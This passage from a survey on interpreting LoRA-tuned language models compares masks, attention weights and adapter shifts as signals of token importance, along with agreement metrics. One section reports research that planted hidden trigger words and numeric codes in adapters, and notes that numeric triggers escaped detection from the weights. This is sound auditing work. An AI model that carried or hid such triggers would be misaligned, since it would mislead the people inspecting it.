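| Attention rollout | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 31.2 | 50.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 43.6 |

The learned mask was best at identifying patches the model could do without, which is what a preserving objective trains it to do, but only third best at identifying the patches whose removal does most damage. Nalmpantis and colleagues attribute this to their mask values collapsing to "keep" or "hide", which leaves the kept patches barely ranked against one another. A preserving mask has a similar advantage when measured by sufficiency rather than comprehensiveness.

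### Masks over the edges and nodes of a graph

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced learned masks for graph neural networks, which pass messages between nodes along the edges of a graph. For each prediction the method fits a table of numbers M, one for each possible edge. If A is the table that records which edges exist, the loss is

−log P(y | A ⊙ sigmoid(M), X)

where ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry, X holds the features of the nodes, and y is the label the network predicted. An edge with a mask value of 0.3 carries 30 percent of its usual message.

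GNNExplainer keeps a node in the explanation if the remaining edges connect it to the node whose label is being explained. It has no separate mask for nodes. Ying and colleagues describe a node whose removal sharply lowers the predicted probability as a good counterfactual explanation, but their loss rewards a high probability for the original label, so GNNExplainer trains a preserving mask.

Two further terms keep the mask small and its values close to 0 or 1. The first is an L1 penalty, which adds 0.005 times the sum of the mask values. It has the weakness that Formby and colleagues point out, so the second term pushes each value towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the weak edges. The resulting graph differs slightly from the one that training optimised, since edges at 0.4 may be removed and edges at 0.6 restored to full weight. A careful user runs the network again on the final graph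 to check whether the prediction stays the same.

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs with small planted patterns, such as 80 five-node "houses" attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. The network had to predict each node's place in the pattern, and a good explanation should select the pattern's edges. GNNExplainer was 17.1 percent more accurate on average than the alternatives, gradients and attention weights, and up to 43.0 percent more accurate on the hardest dataset. The standard network had no attention, so the attention weights came from a separate network, and that comparison therefore involves two models as well as two methods. The planted pattern determines the label, but the trained network may predict the label from only some of the pattern's edges.

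This method is harder to apply to a language model. A graph network can include an edge at 30 percent strength, but a sentence such as "Samtools takes an alignment file as input" is either in the prompt or not, so the gradient can't pass through the step that turns the graph into text. One solution is to write out the whole graph once and mask tokens at the embedding layer, with one gate shared by all of a node's tokens, much as Louizos and colleagues share gates to remove whole groups of weights. The other solution is to sample complete texts and estimate the gradient with REINFORCE, which is noisy.

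### Several good masks for one input

More than one set of tokens can be sufficient for a model's answer. Nalmpantis and colleagues trained an image model to count the red patches in a grid of nine, which it did without error. The red patches are enough to determine the answer, but so are the other patches, because subtracting their number from nine gives the same count. They accept either mask as faithful. The two masks share no patches, and the size penalty pushes training toward the smaller one, regardless of which patches the model actually counts.

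Writers repeat themselves, so a text often contains several words that could each support the same prediction. When either of two strongly negative words is enough for a negative prediction, which one a preserving mask keeps can depend on the random seed, which sets the starting values and the noise. Ying and colleagues note that their objective is not convex, so training may settle on one of several local solutions.

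De Cao and colleagues ran DiffMask with five seeds on the sentiment model and found an average standard deviation of 0.05 for input tokens and 0.03 for hidden states. These low averages suggest stable masks, but they could hide large changes in a few tokens. If nine tokens in ten never changed and the tenth switched between fully kept and fully hidden in two of five runs, the average would also be 0.05. The tokens that switch are often the ones of interest, so reporting how many runs kept each token is more informative. A mask fitted to one input probably needs this check more, because it lacks the stabilizing effect of training on a whole dataset.

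### Weights, margins and fillers

The size penalty also affects which tokens appear important. In the film review example, let the loss be −log P(negative) plus β for each kept token. Suppose "wooden terrible" gets a probability of 0.965, "terrible" alone 0.94 and an empty text 0.50. At β = 0.01, the two-word mask has the lowest loss, 0.056. At β = 0.1, "terrible" alone is best, with a loss of 0.162, and at β = 1 the empty mask is best. Whether "wooden" appears important therefore depends on β, which is not a property of the model.

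DiffMask replaces the weight with the margin m, which is easier to interpret but still has to be chosen. De Cao and colleagues set it to 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering. If a two-label classifier initially gives its predicted label a probability of 0.97, a KL divergence of 0.5 lets that probability fall to about 0.53. A mask at this margin preserves the predicted label but little of the model's confidence. Repeating the fit at several margins shows which tokens the mask keeps at every margin and which it keeps at only one.

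The mask also needs a value to put in place of a hidden token. Using a vector of zeros can distort the result. In an image, for example, a patch of zeros is black, which the model may treat as information. If a feature is already close to zero, replacing it with zeros changes almost nothing, so the feature looks unimportant even if the network relies on it. Ying and colleagues therefore replace hidden features with values drawn from other nodes. Formby and colleagues use random noise with the same mean and spread as the image. DiffMask learns the replacement vector along with the mask.

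A learned filler can itself carry the answer. When De Cao and colleagues fitted a mask and a filler to a single sentence, training hid every hidden state at every layer and still kept the prediction, because the filler had adapted to that one example. Sharing the filler across the dataset prevents this. The red-patch task shows a subtler version: a model that counts red patches directly can reach the right number from the other patches only if it counts the filler as red. (Whatever the filler, masked texts can be as unnatural as those in deletion tests.)

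### Masks that leak the answer

A more serious failure can occur when researchers train the mask predictor together with a new model that makes predictions from the masked input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied two such methods, L2X and INVASE, in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained L2X to keep a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and it still identified the digit with 96.0 percent accuracy.

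The position of a single pixel can distinguish ten digits this reliably, though its brightness cannot. The mask predictor receives the whole image, recognises the digit and keeps a pixel at a position that stands for that digit, and the second network learns the code. A text classifier could do the same by keeping the first token of every positive review and the second token of every negative one. Jethani and colleagues prove that a penalty on mask size favours this outcome. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the optimal mask keeps at most one feature.

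They also prove that joint training leaves out features that only decide which other features matter. In their medical example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a doctor should look at cardiac imaging or a chest X-ray. The mask predictor can use the blood test to select the appropriate image, then hide the test. The second network infers the test result from which image it receives, and the explanation omits the test.

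Training a new model on the masked inputs does not expose the problem, because the new model can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues propose a check called EVAL-X. It trains a separate evaluator on inputs where each feature is removed with probability one half, so the pattern of missing features carries no information about the label. The researcher then gives this evaluator the features that the mask selected. If its accuracy falls sharply, the original accuracy came from the code. The check is weaker for very small masks. A 784-pixel image keeps about 392 pixels during the evaluator's training, so the evaluator has almost certainly never seen an image with only one pixel left.

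Formby and colleagues also train their mask generator and classifier together. They require the classifier to handle unmasked images too and to represent the masked and unmasked versions similarly, and they penalize jagged masks. These conditions restrict the codes that the two networks can develop but do not rule them out, because the shape of a smooth mask can still indicate a class. DiffMask and GNNExplainer avoid this leakage by freezing the model under study, so that it cannot learn a code. A LoRA adapter should also be frozen while the mask is trained, because an adapter trained on masked texts at the same time could learn such a code.

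### Which model's output enters the loss

A mask explains a model only if the loss used to train the mask includes that model's output. DiffMask's loss includes f(x) and f(x̂), both from the model under study, and GNNExplainer's includes the trained network's probability for the label. A mask trained against another quantity explains that quantity instead. L2X explains, at best, the new network that it trains. The same condition applies to the graph mask that Wang and colleagues trained on text similarity.

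The choice of label also matters. Ying and colleagues use the predicted label to ask why the network made its prediction, and the correct label to ask what would lead it to the correct one. These questions differ whenever the network is wrong. DiffMask compares the full output distribution, so its masks also keep evidence for answers the model nearly chose. When the question-answering model gave a wrong answer, the mask kept the tokens of the correct answer about 60 percent of the time.

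When a model generates text, the researcher has to specify which words of the response count as the output, because a mask for the first word can differ from a mask for the probability of the whole response. If the model has a LoRA adapter, f can be the network with the adapter on or off. A mask trained with the adapter on shows which tokens are sufficient for the adapted model's output, but those tokens may have been just as sufficient before fine-tuning.

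## What an adapter shift measures and what it misses

An analyst can measure adapter shift at a single matrix, across the whole hidden state, or from a token's embedding alone. These three measurements can rank the same tokens differently.

### Three versions of the shift

Let ΔW stand for the adapter's whole update to one matrix, (α/r)BA.

The embedding shift is ‖ΔWe‖, the length of the vector the adapter produces from a token's input embedding e. This version needs the least compute because it does not require running the model. An analyst can compute it once for every token in the vocabulary and look it up afterwards. But it ignores context, so "wooden" gets the same score in "wooden acting" and "wooden table". In higher layers, the model never computes the embedding shift, because the matrices there receive hidden states instead of embeddings.

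The matrix shift is ‖ΔWx‖, where x is the hidden state that the adapted matrix receives. Computing it takes one run of the adapted model and gives a separate number for every token at every adapted matrix. The matrix shift depends on context because x already contains information from other tokens, but it leaves out the changes that adapters in lower layers have made to x.

The hidden-state shift is ‖h_adapted − h_base‖, the length of the difference between the adapted and base models' hidden states at one position and layer. Computing it requires running both models on the same text. It reflects the combined effect of every change up to that layer, but does not show where the change came from.

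To see how the last two are related, let x be the base model's input to a matrix and x′ the adapted model's input. The difference between the two outputs is

(W₀ + ΔW)x′ − W₀x = ΔWx′ + W₀(x′ − x)

The matrix shift is the length of the first term. The second term is the change that reaches the position from lower layers, including changes that attention brought in from other tokens.

Suppose an adapter on a value matrix adds (0, 2) to the value vector of "wooden" and nothing to that of "acting". If the attention weight from "acting" to "wooden" is 0.5, the head's output at "acting" changes by (0, 1). The matrix shift of "acting" is zero, but its hidden state has changed because of the word before it.

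| Version | What it requires | Tokens it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding shift, ‖ΔWe‖ | No run of the model | Tokens whose role depends on the surrounding words |
| Matrix shift, ‖ΔWx‖ | One run, adapter on | Tokens that change only through lower layers or other tokens |
| Hidden-state shift, ‖h_adapted − h_base‖ | Two runs, adapter on and off | Tokens whose changed keys or values mainly affect later positions |

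Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, trained adapters that separate these quantities by design. They fine-tuned models that take both images and text, but applied the adapter only to image tokens and only at the value matrices of selected heads, so every text token has a matrix shift of exactly zero. The models still matched or came close to standard LoRA at locating objects in images, because the text positions could receive information from the adapted image tokens through attention.

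The hidden-state shift is also hard to compare across layers. Prasanth K measured it in adapters for Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and found that the rank-4 adapter's average shift rose from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. The shift accumulates from layer to layer, and hidden states themselves usually grow longer with depth, so this rise does not mean that the adapter acts 18 times as strongly at layer 38. Dividing by the length of the base hidden state corrects for the growth in length but not for the accumulation.

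Adding the lengths of shifts from different matrices in one layer has a similar problem, because it mixes different effects. A change to a query affects which tokens a head attends to, while a change to a value affects what information the head takes from them.

### What an adapter responds to

An adapter of low rank ignores most of its input. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, express this with the singular value decomposition, which splits the update into a few separate channels:

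‖ΔWx‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ² (vⱼ·x)²

The adapter responds to each input direction vⱼ with strength σⱼ. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight such directions, so if the matrix takes inputs of 4,096 numbers, at least 4,088 dimensions have no effect on the matrix shift. A token whose input is at right angles to all of these directions has a matrix shift of zero, whatever its role in the sentence.

With a rank of 1, there is only one direction. B and A become single vectors, b and a, and with the scaling factor absorbed into b the adapter's contribution is

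ΔWx = (a·x)b

The vector a is called the read vector and b the write vector. The adapter adds the same vector b for every token, multiplied by a number, a·x, that varies from token to token. When a·x is negative, the adapter pushes the output in the opposite direction. The matrix shift is a length, so it doesn't show the sign. The scale of a·x is also arbitrary, because doubling a and halving b gives the same adapter. Comparing a·x across two rank-1 adapters therefore requires multiplying each value by the length of that adapter's write vector.

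Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used this property to study how a model learns to reason at length. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Their adapter has a rank-1 component at each of seven matrices in each of 64 layers. This makes 448 components, 256 on attention matrices and 192 on feed-forward matrices, with less than 0.03 percent as many trainable numbers as the base model. They compared it with a model that they fine-tuned in full:

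| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The lowest of these shares is also the least certain, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers, so one more or one fewer correct answer with the adapter would change the share by 9 percentage points.

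To find out what the components respond to, Ward and colleagues ran the model on its training texts and collected the 64 passages in which each component's number was most extreme. Another language model then described what they had in common and judged whether the description was clear and had a single meaning. One component responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter mathematical variables, and a third to position numbers in the names of molecules. Compared with neurons in the base model's feed-forward layers on the same texts, the components responded more often to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that organise an argument.

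Only 22 percent of the components had a single clear meaning, about the same as for the neurons. Ward and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They applied it to all 448 numbers at each token, with 16 features active at a time. The autoencoder used about 2,000 features overall, and a language model acting as judge rated 62 percent of them as having a single clear meaning. One responded to "Hmm", and another to the word "is" where it states that two quantities are equal. A single component's number thus often mixes several responses, which the combined pattern of all the numbers can separate. However, Ward and colleagues suspect that such descriptions of a feature's meaning often miss its true role.

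### Reading a planted trigger from the weights

Nobody knows the correct description of a read vector in an ordinary adapter, so De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with known triggers in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. Each of their 48 rank-1 adapters makes Qwen3.6-27B produce a few chosen words when a trigger appears in the prompt. The trigger was a topic word such as "Norway" or "violin" in 32 adapters and a three-digit code in the other 16. They then gave each adapter's read vector to a second model, which they had trained to write text that strongly activates a given direction in Qwen3.6-27B.

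For the topic adapters, 69 percent of the texts written from the read vector named the trigger, counting only the sign of the vector that gave the better result. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which sign that is, and the rate over both signs was 35 percent. For the numeric codes, none of the texts named the trigger, although these adapters produced their words on 95.3 percent of new prompts with the right code and only 0.1 percent of prompts with ordinary wrong codes.

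A token can therefore control an adapter even when this method does not find it from the read vector. The method may be at fault, since a search through 10 million passages of ordinary text found the code 5 percent of the time. The write vectors were easier to interpret. One of the planted output words appeared in 85 percent of the texts for topic adapters and 21 percent of those for numeric adapters.

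De Schamphelaere and colleagues also used the difference between the two models' hidden states at the trigger token, averaged over eight prompts. At layer 50, the resulting texts named the planted words 73 percent of the time for topic adapters and 21 percent for numeric ones. The direction of the difference at a token therefore carries information about what the adapter makes the model do, but the hidden-state shift keeps only the length of the difference.

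### AdapterBias, an early use of token shifts

The idea that larger shifts mark the tokens that matter for a task goes back at least to Fu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *AdapterBias*. Their method adds a vector to every token's representation in each layer of a BERT-type model:

shift of token i = αᵢv

The vector v is the same for all tokens, and a small linear layer computes the weight αᵢ from the token's representation. (This αᵢ is not LoRA's scaling constant.) The linear layer acts as the read vector and v as the write vector, so the method is in effect a rank-1 adapter on one feed-forward matrix per layer.

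Fu and colleagues tested whether tokens need different weights by removing the linear layer, so that every token received the same shift. With the smaller BERT model, the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, fell from 78.0 to 75.7, so token-specific weights helped, but only slightly. Fu and colleagues describe BitFit, an earlier method that trains only the network's constant terms, as also shifting all tokens identically. It averaged 77.7. Much of an adapter's contribution to a task may be a shift common to all tokens, and such a shift does not indicate which tokens matter.

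To see which words received the largest weights, Fu and colleagues added up each word's weights over the 12 layers and drew word clouds. For film reviews, the largest words included "bad", "awful" and "worst". When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the largest words included "yourself", "himself" and "myself". Fu and colleagues point out that many of the incorrect sentences misuse such pronouns, as in "He washed yourself."

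These are plausible words, but Fu and colleagues did not test whether deleting them changed the predictions. The summed weights also don't exactly measure the total shift, because each layer has its own v. A weight of 2 in a layer where v is short may move a token less than a weight of 1 in another layer, and weights of opposite sign cancel in the sum.

### How adapters change attention

Many LoRA adapters act on the query and key matrices, where their effect passes through the attention formula. If the query changes by Δq and a token's key by Δk, the score before scaling and softmax becomes

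(q + Δq)·(k + Δk) = q·k + Δq·k + q·Δk + Δq·Δk

The first term is the original score. The second comes from changing the query while keeping the old key, the third from changing the key while keeping the old query, and the last arises only if both change. A change of any size has no effect on the score if it is at right angles to the vector it multiplies.

Softmax removes a further part of the effect because attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every visible token's score leaves the weights unchanged. When only the query changes, the effect on the relative weights of two tokens j and m depends on Δq·(kⱼ − kₘ).

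Take two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (1, 2) and equal starting scores, and ignore the scaling by √d.

| Change to the query | Length of the change | Added to the two scores | New attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 and 5 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.12 and 0.88 |

The longer change does not affect attention, because both keys have the same first number, while the shorter one moves most of the attention to the second token. Ranking the two changes by matrix shift would therefore put them in the wrong order.

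A shift's effect on attention also depends on the starting weights. Adding 2 to one token's score raises its attention from 0.50 to 0.88, but only from 0.01 to 0.07.

Which matrix the adapter changes also matters. Luo and colleagues note that within one layer, a change to a token's query affects only the output at that token's own position, while a change to its key or value affects the output at other positions that attend to it. If fine-tuning shifts the query of "terrible", the model gathers different information at that word. If it shifts the key or value, the model uses the word differently elsewhere, which is closer to what people mean by importance.

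In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how far attention moves when a typing error or a paraphrase alters the prompt of a LoRA-tuned model. They derive an informal upper limit on this movement, which grows with the size of the adapter's query and key updates. A small update therefore guarantees that the adapter adds little to the movement, but a large one may add a lot or nothing.

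Even when attention moves, the head's output may not. Li and colleagues split the change in what a position receives into two parts, and the same split works for turning an adapter on:

Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)vⱼ + Σⱼ a′ⱼ(v′ⱼ − vⱼ)

The unprimed weights and values belong to the base model and the primed ones to the adapted model. The first sum is the effect of redistributing attention, and the second is the effect of changing the values. Suppose the two tokens in the example have scalar values 0 and 1, and the adapter also lowers the second value to 0.8. Redistribution adds 0.38 to the output and the changed value subtracts 0.18, for a total change of 0.20. If both values had been 1 in both models, the same large shift in attention would not have changed the output.

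### Measuring effect instead of size

The example with two keys is invented, but Prasanth K reports a similar mismatch in a real model. The adapters for Gemma-2-9B shifted hidden states at layer 38 by more than 300, yet the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts. The training loss had fallen from about 2.0 to 1.0, so the adapters must have changed some probabilities, at least on the training texts, but they did not change them enough to alter what the model wrote on the test prompts.

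Qiu and colleagues, however, offer evidence that the size of an adapter's shift can be a useful guide to its effect. They searched for the hidden subject of LoRA adapters for image generators, and found that prompts whose representations align more closely with an adapter's main input directions are much more likely to produce images that are consistent and differ from the base model's. But they compared whole prompts, not the tokens within one, and used alignment only to shortlist prompts. They then generated images from those prompts with and without the adapter to see which ones differed.

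The direct way to measure the effect of part of an adapter is to switch it off and run the model again. Ward and colleagues did this for each of their 448 components and measured the KL divergence from the full adapter's output. Components in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. Components on feed-forward matrices mattered more than those on attention matrices, especially components on the gate matrix, which controls how much of each feed-forward neuron's signal gets through. Without the attention components, the model scored lower on the benchmarks but still better than the base model. Without the feed-forward components, it did badly on all three benchmarks and fell below the base model on one. But training had adjusted the two groups to work together, so the poor scores without feed-forward components do not show what attention adapters could achieve if trained alone.

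Ward and colleagues also tried steering, adding a component's direction to the hidden state to see whether the matching behaviour appears. They call the results inconclusive. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal strength, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack, with words such as "Wait". The experiments show which parts of the adapter matter and which words activate them, but they don't show that a component responding to a kind of word produces the matching behaviour.

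Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, studied where an adapter's effect passes through a model. They trained adapters on the query, key and value matrices of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, using four sets of instructions. They then intervened on the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time and recorded how much the probability of the adapted model's top token changed. They call this path patching, although the intervention applies to a whole block rather than a single path between blocks.

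The feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4 percent of the total effect and the attention blocks for 41.6 percent, although the feed-forward blocks had no adapters. Zuo and colleagues explain that the adapters change the output of attention, which the feed-forward blocks above then transform. Within attention, the adapters on value matrices accounted for about 46 percent of the effect, and those on queries and keys for about 27 percent each.

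The 58.4 percent figure does not isolate LoRA's effect, because removing a block's output removes the work it already did in the base model as well as anything the adapter changed. In an appendix, Zuo and colleagues report a cleaner test, in which they replaced a block's output with the output the same block gives when the adapter is off. On three of the datasets, the feed-forward share was between 62.4 and 63.8 percent for the main adapter, compared with between 56.2 and 60.0 percent in reference measurements without LoRA. Most of the dominance of feed-forward blocks therefore exists before fine-tuning, and the adapter is associated with an increase of about 4 to 6 percentage points.

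The same caution applies to the layer ranking. Only the first three layers ranked among the seven most important on all four datasets, which suggests that adapters for different tasks work in different layers. But a ranking computed from the base model before adapter training agreed fairly well with the ranking from the trained adapters, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.89. The ranking therefore again partly measures how much the model depends on each layer in general.

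Neither study scores individual tokens, but the equation W₀x + ΔWx offers a way to do so, because the second term can be set to zero at one position and kept at all the others. Luo and colleagues already turn the adapter off at every text token during training. Turning it off at one token at a time in a trained model and measuring the output would show the effect of the adapter's response to that token, whereas the matrix shift shows only the size of that response.

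### Do adapters add new features?

Prasanth K used sparse autoencoders to test whether fine-tuning adds something that the base model did not contain. The study covers six layers and adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32, trained on 10,000 general instructions. For each combination of rank and layer, a new autoencoder learned to reconstruct the difference h_adapted − h_base. Prasanth K compared these autoencoders with Gemma Scope, a published set for the base model's hidden states.

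Gemma Scope reconstructed the differences with an error between 1.13 and 2.46 times their length, so an output of all zeros would have been more accurate. The new autoencoders had errors between 0.34 and 0.65 on texts not used to train them. Prasanth K concludes that adapters use directions largely separate from the base model's features, and that an audit with base-model tools could miss what an adapter does.

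The practical warning is reasonable, but the evidence for separate directions is weak. Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole hidden states, not the differences between them. It might reconstruct the difference between two states of the base model just as poorly, and testing that would be a fairer comparison.

The second piece of evidence is that the new features had an average cosine of only 0.071 with their closest Gemma Scope features. The study picks each closest match from 16,384 features, and the best of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.067. Prasanth K instead compares the result with an expected value of about zero, which is correct only for a single random pair. The new features are therefore hardly closer to the old ones than random directions would be. This could be because they are separate directions, or because training left most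 of the autoencoder's features near their random starting points. Prasanth K notes that the study lacks a comparison between two autoencoders trained separately on the base model, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

Hu and colleagues' analysis of GPT-3 suggests the opposite, because the adapter amplified directions already present in the original weight matrix. Their analysis looked at a weight matrix, while the other study looked at hidden states many layers later, so both findings could be correct for the models studied.

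### Tokens the base model already handled

No version of adapter shift shows how much the model relies on a token it already processed correctly before fine-tuning, such as "terrible" in the invented film review.

The image models of Luo and colleagues are a real example of this. The words of a user's request determine which object the model should look for, but those words all have a matrix shift of zero because the adapter never acts on text. Someone who ranked the input by matrix shift would conclude that only the image mattered.

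A small shift can therefore mean either that both models depend on the token or that neither uses it, and only a test of the output can distinguish the two cases.

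## How to compare the signals and test them against the model

A comparison of attention weights, masks and adapter shifts must use one model and one output, such as the adapted film review classifier and its probability of "negative". The mask's loss must use that same model and output, and the attention weights must come from the position that produces the label. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between explanation methods to differences in choices like these, including what it means for a feature to be absent. When two methods make different choices, there is usually no clear answer as to which explanation is correct.

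### Units, directions and scales

A node mask gives a tool such as Samtools a single score, while the other signals score each token in the tool's name, so the analyst has to combine those token scores before comparing the signals. Attention weights are shares of a total, so it is natural to add them. Adding adapter shifts would favour long or frequent names, so an average or a maximum is safer. For a preserving mask over tokens, the maximum makes sense because one visible fragment can reveal the whole word.

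Explanations can appear to agree more when they are compared over larger units of text. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compared six explanation methods on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The methods often chose different tokens from the same phrase, such as "are" and "standing", and agreed more when the comparison used phrases. But using phrases also raises chance agreement. If ten tokens form five two-word phrases, two random selections of three tokens share 30 percent of their tokens on average, but about 53 percent of the phrases containing those tokens.

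Higher scores should mean greater importance for every signal. If a deleting mask stores the probability of keeping a token, the analyst subtracts it from 1. For scores that can be negative, such as contribution weights, the analyst must decide whether to rank tokens by absolute or signed value. Absolute values are more consistent with adapter shifts, which are lengths and can't be negative.

The raw values still have different scales. Attention weights sum to one over the text, mask values can all be high at once, and adapter shifts have no upper limit. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them said that raw values from different explanation methods are not directly comparable. Comparing ranks or shares of the total avoids this problem. For example, in the invented review "The wooden acting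 was terrible", "wooden" accounts for 67 percent of the summed adapter shift.

The natural reference for attention is an even spread, which gives each of n visible tokens a weight of 1/n. A weight of 0.05 is a quarter of the even share in a five-token text but five times the even share in a 100-token text. In the review, the even share is 0.20, so "terrible", at 0.22, receives barely more. For a unit of several tokens, the reference is the sum of their even shares, so a name that occupies six of 60 tokens has a reference of 0.10. Masks have no equivalent reference, because their total depends on the size penalty.

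### Rank correlation and top-k overlap

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a token's two ranks and n is the number of tokens. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The review gives these values:

| Pair of signals | All five tokens | Without "The" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and preserving mask | 0.4 | 1.0 |
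| Attention and adapter shift | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Preserving mask and adapter shift | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Attention and the mask rank the last four words in the same order, and the attention sink alone lowers the correlation between the two signals to 0.4. An analyst should therefore decide before seeing the results whether to exclude sinks, and apply the same choice to all three signals.

The correlation between two random rankings averages zero but varies widely in short texts. Its standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1) for n tokens, which is 0.5 for five tokens and 0.1 for 101. Two random rankings of five tokens have a correlation of 0.6 or more in 21 of 120 cases, so a correlation of 0.6 in one short sentence is weak evidence of agreement. An average over many texts is more reliable.

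Kendall's τ is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Like Spearman's measure, it counts unimportant tokens as well as important ones. If two methods agree on the top two of 20 tokens, in the same order, and rank the other 18 at random, their expected τ is only 0.19, even though they agree on the part of the ranking a reader would care about.

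Top-k overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k, so it ignores the lower ranks. For an input of n tokens, two random lists share k²/n tokens on average. With ten tokens and k = 3, that is 0.9 tokens, and the lists share at least one token in 71 percent of cases but two or more in only 18 percent. One shared token is therefore almost no evidence that the signals agree. To correct for chance, the analyst can subtract the expected overlap, k/n, and divide by 1 − k/n. Two shared tokens out of three then score 0.52 instead of 0.67.

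A large k raises the overlap automatically, and a small one can leave out important tokens. Kamp and colleagues choose k separately for each text by counting only the tokens that score higher than their neighbours and the text's average. If the two lists then differ in length, the number of tokens they are expected to share by chance is the product of their lengths divided by n.

### How far explanation methods agree

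Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and several based on gradients. For an LSTM, an older type of network, they compared the top 11 words each method chose in news texts, about a quarter of an average text. Random lists would share about 25 percent of their words. Two closely related gradient methods shared 61 percent, but most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10 percent of the words at the same rank. When the top five features come from a table of only seven, random lists would share 71 percent, so overlap in that test is much less informative.

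*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attention with LIME and four gradient-based methods on five datasets. On DistilBERT, the average τ between attention rollout and each of the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. Those methods also disagreed with one another. Two pairs reached values between 0.39 and 0.60, but in each pair one method builds on the other. No other pair exceeded 0.29.

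In a BiLSTM, the kind of network that Jain and Wallace had studied, some of the other methods agreed closely with each other, with τ as high as 0.97, but attention's τ with any of them never exceeded 0.32. Attention's low agreement with other methods was therefore unusual in the BiLSTM but not in the transformer.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines how stable attention is when the model changes slightly. Across ten copies of a language model with small random changes to their weights, rankings of tokens by average attention received had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.637. Among variants produced by fine-tuning, the order was unstable for 14.5 percent of neighbouring token pairs. This evidence comes from ten sentences, and the paper describes it as preliminary. It suggests that a comparison of signals on one adapter may not hold for another adapter trained on the same data,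 but it does not limit how well two signals can agree on one fixed model.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asks language models to explain how they decide whether two records describe the same thing. It measures how many of the features a model changes to reverse its answer are also among those it listed as most important. The overlap was low for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 and higher for Claude-4.6. These explanations are the models' own reports, not internal signals, but a similar mismatch could appear between attention weights and a mask that deletes tokens.

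*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods for a related problem, tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples. It too reports high agreement within families of methods, such as those based on gradients, but not across them.

Agreement among related methods does not prove that any of them is faithful, because it may reflect shared assumptions. Two methods that both favour early tokens will agree even if those tokens do not affect the model's output. Agreement can also rise because the model changes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), for example, makes agreement between explanation methods part of a network's training objective. Disagreement does not prove that a method is wrong either, since Neely and colleagues point out that several rankings may be faithful at once. Checking whether a ranking is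 faithful requires changing the input and observing the model's output.

### Deletion and unnatural text

When a deletion test changes the output, the cause may be the loss of an important word or the unnaturalness of the remaining text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unnatural altered film reviews were for two versions of the language model Gemma-2b. They fine-tuned one with LoRA to classify the reviews, and the other was an off-the-shelf version that follows general instructions. They counted a sentence as unnatural for a model if it was less likely under that model than 99 percent of a sample of 200 original sentences.

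The ranges below cover three explanation methods that chose which tokens to alter and, in the last row, three editing models:

| Change to the chosen tokens | Unnatural for the LoRA-tuned model | Unnatural for the off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replace them with an "unknown word" marker | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Replace them with a mask marker | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
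| Block attention to them | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Have an editing model rewrite them | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The low figures for the LoRA-tuned model do not prove that its predictions on damaged text are sound. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in style, so the tuned model may just be insensitive to the damage.

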